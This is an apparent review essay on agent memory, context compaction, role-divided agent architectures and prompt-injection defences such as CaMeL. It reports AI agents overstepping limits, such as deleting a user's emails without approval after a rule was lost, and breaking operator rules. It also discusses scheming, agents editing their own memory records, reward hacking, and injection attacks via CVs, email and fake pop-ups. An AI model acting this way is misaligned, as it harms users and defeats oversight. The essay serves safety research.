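ChatGPT shows how far commercial assistants have moved away from limited memory. It used to rely on a list of saved memories, which tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, in which ChatGPT reviews past conversations and curates its own memories. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports on a new version from June 2026. In OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. Those tests did not measure whether the memory makes answers safer. Users have some control over what ChatGPT draws on, through settings for saved memories and past chats. By the end of October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026)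 treated memory as a standard part of every account, alongside chats and settings.

Newer products have less use for a reset between sessions. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and Grok Bot as always-on assistants, and reports that one dot can now work on several of its user's computers. The article doesn't explain how they store information, but an assistant that works around the clock needs to keep track of what it is doing. Coding agents already combine persistent files with session summaries. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among products that rely on such summaries.

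### Do any deployed models learn in their weights?

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a frontier model's weights are frozen once its developer deploys it, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them. When ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations more widely, one reader of Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) wondered whether OpenAI was lightly retraining the model for each user. Other commenters thought it wasn't, because ChatGPT either retrieved a detail from an earlier session or missed it, as a search would, whereas retraining should produce vaguer recall. They also argued that a personal model would tie each user to particular machines, which is expensive. The commenters were inferring this from outside the company, but their view fits OpenAI's own description of dreaming.

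Research systems have gone further. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own training data and makes lasting changes to its weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service for deployed agents. Researchers have also built neural memories, parts of a network that keep learning while the model runs. In November 2026, The Rio Times (*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*) reported on a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started again from the original weights, and nobody appears to have replicated the result.

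The vendor Cognitum One (2026) claimed in a press release that its product can patch the weights of models running on a customer's own hardware. This is too little evidence to show that the product learns reliably in use, but it is a reason not to say that no deployed model does.

Developers have good reasons not to update a model's weights after deployment. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that a team would first need ways to detect poisoned data, check that old abilities still work, and undo a bad update. Others are working to remove the limit. The founders of Engram, a start-up featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Developers could therefore reverse the choice to freeze weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that some alignment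 research assumes frozen weights.

### Could memory change what a system aims at?

Herd predicts that agents will get more memory because agents without it make poor employees, and employers would pay for ones that learn from experience. Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but cannot learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but would never learn from experience which two fields on a form people tend to reverse.

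An agent that learns on the job may learn things that alter how it applies its values. A child who finds out where meat comes from may become a vegetarian without acquiring any new concern for animals. Herd argues that an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might likewise conclude that some AI systems count as people, and store that conclusion. It would then act very differently, though its values and weights would be the same. Developers would like to block such conclusions while allowing useful ones, such as which folder a report belongs in, but Herd doubts that they can separate the two neatly. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that a system that schemes (pursues hidden aims) only occasionally when it is first deployed could become a consistent schemer through updates to its memory.

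The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Herd mentions the Nova conversations, in which a chatbot claims to be self-aware and to want to survive, and long exchanges between models that ended in radical statements, but has not studied these reports closely or reproduced them. The exchanges between models needed only a context window, so wiping memory between sessions would not have prevented them. Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents became less safe after learning from harmless tasks is more relevant, but those agents seem to have become more willing to act, which is different from adopting new values.

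Herd proposes testing the idea by giving a simple agent a memory in a text-based virtual world and seeing what it comes to believe. When the essay appeared in April 2025, Herd thought agents were not yet competent enough to direct their own memory. OpenClaw now writes its own memory files, so that part of Herd's forecast has come true.

DeChant expects memories to mislead agents in more ordinary ways. A household robot might see its owner go next door to borrow sugar and later, when asked to bake cookies, walk into the neighbour's flat to get some. It would remember the trip accurately but would have missed that the owner asked permission. A set of remembered episodes might also weaken a model's safety training, as hundreds of examples in a prompt can.

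### Limits a designer could impose

DeChant argues that designers should limit what an agent can do with its memory, rather than remove the memory altogether. In this proposal, people can read the memories, either in plain language or through reliable summaries and answers to questions, and users can add and delete them. Designers store the memories so that they can be detached from the rest of the system. The agent cannot alter them, because an agent rewarded for the results it reports could otherwise earn more by editing its record instead of doing better work.

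OpenClaw's plain text files meet DeChant's first three conditions fairly well but fail the fourth, because the agent can edit them. ChatGPT's dreaming also seems to conflict with the fourth, since an automatic process keeps the memories up to date. A strict ban on agent edits would block useful ones too. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw wrote her approval rule into its memory file, and under the fourth condition she would have had to do that herself.

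Deleting a memory is harder than it looks, even when it is stored outside the model's weights. Wibowo and Polyzos note that many retrieval stores mark an entry as deleted but keep the data until a resource-intensive clean-up removes it. If products began to store memories in the weights, deleting and detaching them would become much harder because, as DeChant observes, methods for making a model unlearn something are not yet reliable. DeChant proposes these conditions as research principles and did not test whether agents that meet them behave more safely.

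### What forgetting does to ability

Experiments have measured two drawbacks of forgetting, lost ability and lost instructions. To measure lost ability, Salle and colleagues gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper from scratch, and compacted the context at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every compaction point. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when the scaffold compacted the context late and 0.38 when it did so early. The sample was small, with three papers and two runs of each per setting.

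The agents lost little because their work was in files, which they could reread after every summary. Nobody deleted the files, so the experiment measures the effect of a shorter context rather than the effect of having no memory. An agent that began each session with an empty folder would presumably do much worse on a job lasting several days.

Salle and colleagues also saved the full history to disk and told the agent where to find it. This brought no clear benefit, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Very long contexts can also reduce accuracy. *Slipstream* (2026) cites losses of between 13.9% and 85% as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there.

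### Losing the rules and keeping the task

The loss of instructions is larger, and task scores can hide it. In another of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents rebuilt a command-line program from its documentation under three rules: they could not copy the original, use the internet, or base their version on the existing program. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of a possible three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the model had explicit instructions from the scaffold to keep any constraints. Each summary replaces the last, so a rule omitted once is rarely restored. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

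Summaries also lose instructions from real users. The researchers extracted 269 instructions from 44 sessions with coding agents and found that 19% did not survive the next summary. The summaries lost only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can tell from half-finished code what it is building, but not, for example, that the billing folder was off limits.

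Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. On average, only 17% of users' rules survived. Some of their test histories joined more than a hundred unrelated chats, so a rule from the first chat may well have looked obsolete by the last. Salle and colleagues' real sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary coding work. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 naturally occurring rules from software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them, so the artificial histories explain only part of the loss.

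A missing rule does harm only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. Salle and colleagues' agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain when they started. Wang and colleagues tested the link more directly by giving an agent an inbox and much the same instruction that Yue gave OpenClaw. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the rule after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the text was a large part of the problem but not all of it. The test used one open model, and its 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five wordings of "continue",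 so they were not fully independent.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a similar comparison on seven models. Each model received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. The table gives the share of 27 attempts in which the model broke the rule:

| Model | Never given the rule | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
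| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |

For the top two models, compaction looks worse than never giving the rule, but with 27 attempts each, the differences are only six cases and three. GLM-5.1 had a perfect result because its summaries kept the rule. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when he put the rule back into the same summary, it never did. This is the best evidence that the missing text causes the violations. The overall rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Chen kept the summaries very short. When he lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%.

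Violations of company rules rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for acts that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. An operator's own rules are thus most at risk, because nothing in the model's training reinforces them.

This problem is largely avoidable. In Chen's experiment, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved, but raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction. Restoring the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, also reduced violations to zero. Wang and colleagues stored users' rules separately from the summary and kept over 90% of them. An agent can still ignore a rule that is in its context, as some did in the inbox test, so an enforced limit is also needed for any action that must never happen.

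### Forgotten warnings and missing records

Systems can also forget what they have learned about danger. Wibowo and Polyzos give the example of an agent that loses track of a user's allergy and then suggests something harmful, but they don't measure how often this happens. The robot planner that stored unsafe instructions is preliminary evidence that remembered warnings help. DeChant proposes letting users add warnings about dangers the agent hasn't encountered, so that one agent's accident could protect others.

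The operator's software can log a system's inputs and actions whether or not the model remembers them, so an assistant can forget every conversation while its operator keeps full transcripts. This answers another objection to limited memory, that it leaves investigators without a record. Investigators lose evidence only if the operator doesn't keep logs, which can happen even when an assistant remembers its users for years.

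DeChant sees a use for memory in monitoring, because nobody can watch everything an agent does, but people could check a well-designed memory to see whether the agent has done something before. But if the agent can edit its memory, investigators cannot rely on it, and even an unedited note may not be truthful. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes a separate record of every action, including the evidence the system used and the rule that authorised it. Such a record would help in Yue's case, where AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* can only report her own account of the lost instruction. A log of the text the model received after compaction would show whether the instruction was missing and whether an old "be proactive" instruction was still there.

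A log helps to limit memory only if the agent can't read it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk and told the agent where it was, so the agent could use it as memory. Logs also hold the private information that forgetting is meant to remove. A medical practice's assistant may no longer recall a patient's prescription, but the prescription is still in the operator's transcripts, and deleting it there would also delete evidence of what the assistant did with it.

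## Does dividing work among bounded components contain failures?

Dividing work among components can contain a failure if something checks what each component passes on, but without that check the failure often spreads. Division has made one system reliable enough to take a million steps without a mistake, but the claim that it makes systems safer still rests mainly on argument. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, has been developing that argument since 2019.

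### From AI services to role architectures

Drexler started from how developers already build AI systems. They pick a problem, define what counts as solving it, and train a system to solve it. He called the result a service if it performs a bounded task, so a translation program is a service even if it translates better than any human. *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report, explains how such narrow systems could add up to general ability. Creating a new service is itself a task, so one service can build others as needed, until together they can do whatever a single all-purpose agent could.

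A system with an open-ended goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. A service that has to translate a document by noon benefits from either only if it helps with the translation before then. Services also exchange information through defined channels, so engineers can work out what information a service could have from its inputs, even if they can't follow its reasoning.

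Shah had two doubts. He thought a model with external memory might plan on its own while in use, whatever its training had rewarded. He also expected a single agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one, because in image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems assembled from separately designed parts.

By early 2023, Drexler could use language models as more flexible components. His open agency model assigns planning, criticism, choice, action and monitoring to separate roles. A single powerful agent would keep its goals and plans inside itself, where people might not be able to read them. In an open agency, people supply the goals as prompts, which they can change, and several models write competing plans, most of which go unused. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so the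 roles limit what each system does without limiting how capable it is.

In March 2023 Drexler broadened this into what he calls role architectures, in which one general model might fill several roles with a different prompt for each. He wanted to get safe results from models that usually do roughly what people intend but occasionally make serious mistakes. He argued for keeping the stakes of any one proposal or action low and carrying out large plans in small steps that people can revise.

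In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) gives another reason to expect models to stay within such roles. Animals have a drive to survive because evolution removed those that lacked one. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance on tasks and does not directly reward it for continuing to exist. Drexler therefore expects that models will, by default, respond to requests rather than pursue aims of their own. But he acknowledges that a model can imitate the ambitious people in its training text, and that some kinds of training, some designs and commercial pressure could also produce lasting goals.

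The 2025 essay reduces the structure to planning, choice, implementation and feedback, and claims that it offers "risk reduction, not elimination". It also warns that developers and customers select systems that please people, and that these systems may harm those people, as social media feeds that maximise engagement have done. This danger has little to do with ambitious agents, and dividing the work would not remove the selection pressure behind it, since every component could be pleasing and harmful in the same way.

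### One task in five roles

Suppose the medical practice is losing money because patients miss appointments, and its manager asks an AI system for help. Three planning models each write a proposal. One suggests text reminders, another phone calls, and the third booking two patients into every slot. None of the proposals has been carried out yet.

Other models criticise the proposals. One estimates the costs, another points out that a relative might read the reason for the visit in the draft text message, and a third points out that double booking will mean long waits whenever everybody turns up. The manager then chooses the text reminders and removes the reason for the visit.

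A sending component carries out the plan. It receives phone numbers and appointment times but no medical records, and it may send one message to each of 100 patients over two weeks. It doesn't read the patients' replies, because a reply could contain a planted instruction. A monitoring component compares the messages with the attendance records and reports that a dozen went to old numbers. The manager corrects the list before extending the scheme to everyone else.

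If the sending component malfunctions, at most 100 patients receive a wrong message, and no message can reveal a diagnosis from the records. Both limits hold only if ordinary software enforces them. A bad plan is harder to contain, because a critic or the manager has to catch it. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics for this reason. Role architectures allow a practice to save money by using one model for every role, but its critics might then share the planner's blind spots. If the model has never learned that some patients share a phone with a relative, adding two more copies of it as critics won't help catch a plan that overlooks this.

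The components may also develop interests that conflict with the manager's. A commenter on the open agency essay warned that even well-behaved components would be under pressure to win larger budgets, which could distort the system. Another replied that every component leaves a record and that people would stop using a model they caught deceiving them, though this only addresses deception that people catch. The second commenter also thought the cross-checking would take perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware, which a company might accept where it would be liable for a mistake.

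### Tasks that do not divide

Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that the original proposal faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo argued that many tasks can't be divided cleanly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo accepted that a powerful AI system might well have parts, but he doubted that people could specify those parts, or even understand them, without making the system much worse than one that had learned its own internal divisions.

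Something also has to decide which services to use. For a large and unfamiliar task, this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow a plan over a long period, so it might be the kind of agent that Drexler wants to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, so the dispute is again about how well such a system would perform.

Ngo also expected companies to remove people, since a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's strategy. The company's bounded services could then together pursue an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo thought a superintelligence made of services was significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than one that pursued unbounded goals.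 Their main disagreement was therefore about whether the safer design could compete.

Later experiments give some support to both sides. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system. Independent agents work alone, and the system combines their results; centralised agents report to a coordinator; decentralised agents talk directly to each other; and hybrid systems use both a coordinator and direct communication. The researchers tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same.

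The centralised arrangement scored 80.8% higher than the single agent on financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate questions. Every multi-agent arrangement scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent on a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones. Decentralised agents scored 9.2% higher than the single agent at browsing the web. These are relative changes, so a 70% fall would take a success rate of 50% down to 15%.

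Some of the loss occurs because agents spend part of a fixed computing budget explaining things to one another, which leaves less for the work. A customer who paid for more computing might lose less, but the extra computing can be substantial. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that agents used 15 times as many tokens. Information is also lost when an agent condenses what it knows into a message. Earlier work cited in the paper found that agents' pictures of the situation overlapped by only 34% after 10 interactions.

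Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make performance worse. This result is especially awkward for Drexler because more tasks will pass that point as models improve, and developers who divide the work for safety will give up performance. The 45% is a tendency rather than a fixed boundary, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The statistical model is better at comparing designs, and it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

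### When one component holds the whole problem

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in 2022 that dividing a system may only move the danger into one of its parts. In a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler, he argued that components too weak to be dangerous will also lack what makes intelligence useful. In his view, if the system can do something important, at least one component must be generally intelligent, and making that component safe is "a whole alignment problem".

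One reply to Soares points out that Drexler's model never required the components to be weak, and argues that the proposal relies on how hard it would be for very capable systems to conspire when they work independently. This only partly answers the objection, because if the planner is highly capable, either it has to be safe or something else has to catch its dangerous plans.

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposes to catch them by mathematical proof. People and AI systems would first build a formal model of the relevant part of the world, along with a formal statement of which outcomes to avoid. A planner would then search for a policy, and a verified program would check how that policy performs across the whole range of worlds that the model allows. Other AI systems could make the check faster but could not change its result. In his reply to Soares,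 davidad accepted that the planner would be the component with enough general intelligence to be dangerous. He was relying on the check to control it.

A proof of this kind is only as good as its model of the world and its list of outcomes to avoid, and it is only a hypothesis that people can build either well enough. One commenter noted that finding a suitable policy might amount to building and aligning a general AI system, and that a capable planner would tend to exploit any gap in the specification. davidad has since said that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, makes the draft largely outdated. He also conceded that his approach bypasses the central problem, if that problem is to build a system humanity could defer to forever. He meant the approach as a stopgap for the most dangerous period.

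Limiting a planner's time and resources doesn't limit what its plans would do if carried out. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service could finish on time and within its budget, yet produce a plan that involved deceiving people or even causing human extinction. A person who read the plan might reject it, but someone in a hurry might pass it straight to other machines. Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then belong to the plan and not to the service, which should make them easier to find and fix, though he couldn't fully say why. His reply is reasonable for plans that people can read and understand, but this distinction helps little when a dangerous plan looks harmless to everyone who checks it.

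Wei Dai also argued that the services that would make the system safer, such as one that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be, may need many simpler services to exist first, and people could already be using those to do harm by then. Somebody could also combine the services into a single agent with open-ended goals. Drexler's view, as Shah understood it, was that such an agent would not be much more capable than the services themselves. But unless somebody enforces the division between services, a system's owner can still remove it.

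### Training a component for a short horizon

A deadline limits how long a component works, but it doesn't determine what the component learned to aim for during training. Drexler expects services to be myopic, meaning that they optimise for the current task and ignore what happens afterwards. MONA, a training method that Sebastian Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, is meant to produce something close to this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets credit for an early step if a high score follows later, so it can learn to use the early step to set up a later cheat. MONA gives credit for each step separately, based partly on an overseer's judgement of whether the step is a good idea. The overseer considers the later consequences, and training gives the model no incentive to set up a cheat that would raise its score only at a later step.

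In one of the experiments, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training encouraged it to write easy tests that its own code would pass, and MONA removed that incentive. The method doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step. It also gives up good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. That would make it hard to apply to Ngo's overseer service, because whoever approved the service's steps would have to judge long plans made by a system that might understand the world better than they do.

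### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task about as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models that tried to solve the whole puzzle alone usually solved it with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

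Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes several separate calls to the model for each move. Each call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier history, and has to return the next move and the new position. MAKER counts identical answers as votes and keeps calling the model until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. With *k* = 3, it accepts an answer immediately if the first three calls all return it. If those calls split two to one, the leading answer needs at least two more votes.

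Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, that there is only one wrong answer it could give instead, and that the votes are independent. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At an accuracy of 99%, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1, and requiring a lead of *k* votes raises them to 99^*k* to 1. To finish without an error, the system has to get all *s* moves right, which happens with probability

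P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For 20 disks, the size of the lead makes an enormous difference:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | effectively 0 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | effectively 0 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 votes | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

With a lead of three votes, a wrong move is very unlikely at any one step, but the system would still make about 1.08 errors on average over 1,048,575 steps. A lead of four makes an error unlikely over the whole puzzle. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

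This works only because the pieces are so small. A component that made 100 moves per call, with 99% accuracy on each move, would get the whole batch right 37% of the time, and voting would require entire batches to match. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece.

The real run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. It got roughly one in a thousand of its shorter answers wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough. MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

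However, the votes were not perfectly independent. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason. Move 10,241 took 18 votes because, in the losing answers, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. The researchers reduced such shared mistakes by discarding answers that were very long or broke the required format, both signs of muddled reasoning.

Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If its accuracy on that step is 45% and the system requires a lead of four votes, the right answer wins only 31% of the time. The critics Drexler proposes could fail in the same way if they all came from one model, because their agreement would then add little evidence that a plan is sound.

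MAKER shows that a divided system can carry out a known plan reliably, but that doesn't make the system safe. The researchers put the full strategy into every prompt, so no component had to decide what to do. Voting selects the answer that the model gives most often, whether or not it is harmless. If the plan had been to send fraudulent invoices, the same method could have made the fraud more reliable, and a component that sees only one step can't detect what the steps do together. Misleading text in the shared input could also bias every vote toward the same wrong answer.

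Meyerson and colleagues expect dividing work into very small tasks to improve safety. A component with a tiny task needs little information and few permissions, people can audit each step, and small models can do most of the work. It would also be harder for independent components to collude. These reasons are sensible, but the experiment couldn't test them because it included no attack and no opportunity to do harm.

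The researchers also began to address Ngo's problem of tasks that nobody has divided in advance. In a preliminary experiment, models split long multiplications into simpler problems and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Unlike writing Ngo's essay, though, multiplication is a task people already know how to divide.

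### How errors grow when agents work together

MAKER's components pass on a move and a list of disks, and the software can reject anything in the wrong format. Most multi-agent systems pass on ordinary text instead. If the practice's sorting component wrongly reports that a patient has stopped a blood thinner, the drafting component may base its whole reply on that mistake. Taking away the drafting component's access to the address book would not prevent this, because permissions limit what a component can do directly and don't stop it from passing on mistakes.

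Kim and colleagues cite work by Cemri and others that identified 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. The annotators agreed closely when classifying failures (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Such a list can help an engineer find a fault, but it can't show whether a single agent would have failed less often.

Kim and colleagues found that errors among agents working independently were 17.2 times the level for a single agent. With a central coordinator, they were 4.4 times that level. The researchers think the coordinator helped because it checked the agents' work before combining it. Both factors measure errors in the step-by-step record of the work, including extra work caused by poor coordination, rather than the rate of wrong final answers. On this measure, the coordinator prevented much of the increase in errors but didn't bring them down to the level of a single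 agent.

The factor of 17.2 is better read as evidence of what happens when a system combines separate pieces of work without checking them. It cannot come from one agent misleading another, because the independent agents did not communicate.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies agents that do communicate, with equations like those for an infectious disease. Let **s**(*t*) list how far each agent has taken up an error by round *t*. The matrix *A* records which agents receive messages from which others, β is the rate at which an agent takes up an error from another, and δ is the rate at which it drops one. While the error is still rare,

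s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t),

where *I* is the identity matrix. The error grows at first if βρ(*A*) > δ. Here ρ(*A*) is the largest eigenvalue of *A*, which is higher in more densely connected groups.

In a group of five agents that all read each other's messages, ρ(*A*) is 4. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, then βρ(*A*) is 0.4, which is greater than δ, so the error grows by about 10% per round. If better checking raises δ to 0.5, the error shrinks by about 10% per round. Cutting connections between agents could have the same effect.

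*From Spark to Fire* compared this model with real groups of agents and found that errors spread rapidly through groups with a central hub and more slowly through decentralised ones. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that a central coordinator limits errors, but the two studies measured different things. *From Spark to Fire* tracked how much of the system an error reached. The hub's job probably matters too. A hub that checks each piece of work can stop a mistake before other agents use it, while one that only relays messages can send a mistake to every agent at once.

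A central coordinator is also a single point of failure, because an attacker who controls it can reach every component. Its checks add little protection if it only runs the same model again. In the blood thinner case, a better check would be to compare the sorter's report with the patient's original message before passing the report to the drafting component.

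## Can separating instructions from untrusted data protect a system that uses tools?

The sorting component misreported a blood thinner by accident, but someone could make it fail on purpose by sending the practice a message that includes text a model treats as an instruction. If designers separate instructions from untrusted data, such text can no longer determine what the system does, and very few attacks have succeeded against such designs in tests. However, the text can still supply false information, and the separation usually makes the system less useful.

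### Why a model obeys text it should only read

A stranger's email reaches the model in the same stream of text as the system prompt and the user's request. A label can mark where the email begins, but the label is also text, and nothing forces the model to treat the email as data rather than instructions.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker supplies text that should be data, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with queries that separate the command from the data. Language models make no such distinction internally, so David C thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

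The damage that hidden instructions can do depends on the model's tools. A job applicant who hides text in a CV might get a screening model to recommend him. If that model can also open files and send email, he might obtain the other candidates' applications. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can. This is a strong reason to follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. He also passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A model reading a patient's email could then request an appointment but not open another patient's record.

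Many ordinary tasks break that rule. For example, if the practice manager types "send the report to the address in Bob's message", the system has to read Bob's message and then use a file that Bob cannot open.

### A plan written before anything is read

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls his 2023 proposal to split such a job between two models. One has tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads the text but has no tools. However, planted text can make the reading model return the wrong address, and the system will then send the report there. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to fix this weakness and presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

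In CaMeL, the manager's request goes to a planning model. This planner sees the request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program along these lines:

```
message = latest_message(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("Which address does Bob give?", message)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The planner doesn't receive Bob's message, the address or the report. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the message and passes it to the reader, a second model that has no tools and must return text in the form of an email address.

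The interpreter also tags every value. A tag records where the value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The address is tagged as coming from Bob's message, and the report is tagged as coming from the practice's files and readable only by staff. Before sending the email, the interpreter gives the proposed action and the tags to a policy, a small function that someone wrote in advance to allow or deny the action. The practice's policy might allow the email if the address belongs to a member of staff and otherwise have the system ask the manager.

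Suppose an attacker has hidden in Bob's message an instruction to send the patient list to an outsider. The reader may try to follow the instruction, but it can't send anything, and the program has no line that opens the patient list. The attacker can still make the reader return the outsider's address, which would send the report to the wrong person. Because the address doesn't belong to a member of staff, the policy makes the system ask the manager before anything leaves the practice.

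This design can also protect privacy. Reading a message is easier than writing a program, so the practice could run a small reader on its own computer and rent a powerful planner from an AI company. That company would receive the manager's requests but not the patients' emails.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the main guarantee, control-flow integrity, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The system's tool calls and their order must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. If the program has branches, untrusted text can influence which one the system takes but cannot add a new one. The interpreter enforces this, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls everything the reader returns.

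Separating instructions from untrusted data protects a system that uses tools only if the planner, the tools and the request itself can all be trusted. If a manager pastes text from a malicious website into her request, for example, the planner receives that text as part of the request.

Control-flow integrity also doesn't restrict which values the tools receive. CaMeL relies on policies for that, and a policy can be wrong. If the practice trusted every address that had ever written to it, an attacker could gain that trust by first sending a harmless email. Debenedetti and colleagues accept that users have to write policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that even he has trouble thinking such rules through.

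Even a correct policy on recipients won't detect a false statement. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the user's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can change what the email says, even though it cannot add a recipient. Similarly, a forged message saying that a patient has stopped her blood thinner would pass through CaMeL as ordinary data, and the practice might act on it.

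False content can also push a system from one planned branch to another. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner prepares for common obstacles, such as a cookie-consent pop-up. If an attacker disguises an advertisement as that pop-up, the agent clicks on it and lands on a malicious site without departing from its plan. A policy is little help because the action is only a click at certain coordinates, and the same click could log in or delete a file. The researchers tested two extra checks, one against the page's underlying code and one by a second model, and designed attacks that exploit the weaknesses of each.

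Some tasks don't fit the design. If the manager says "do what Bob asks in his message", the planner cannot write the program, because only the message contains the steps. FIDES, a related system, lets the planner open the message but then restricts what the planner may do without approval.

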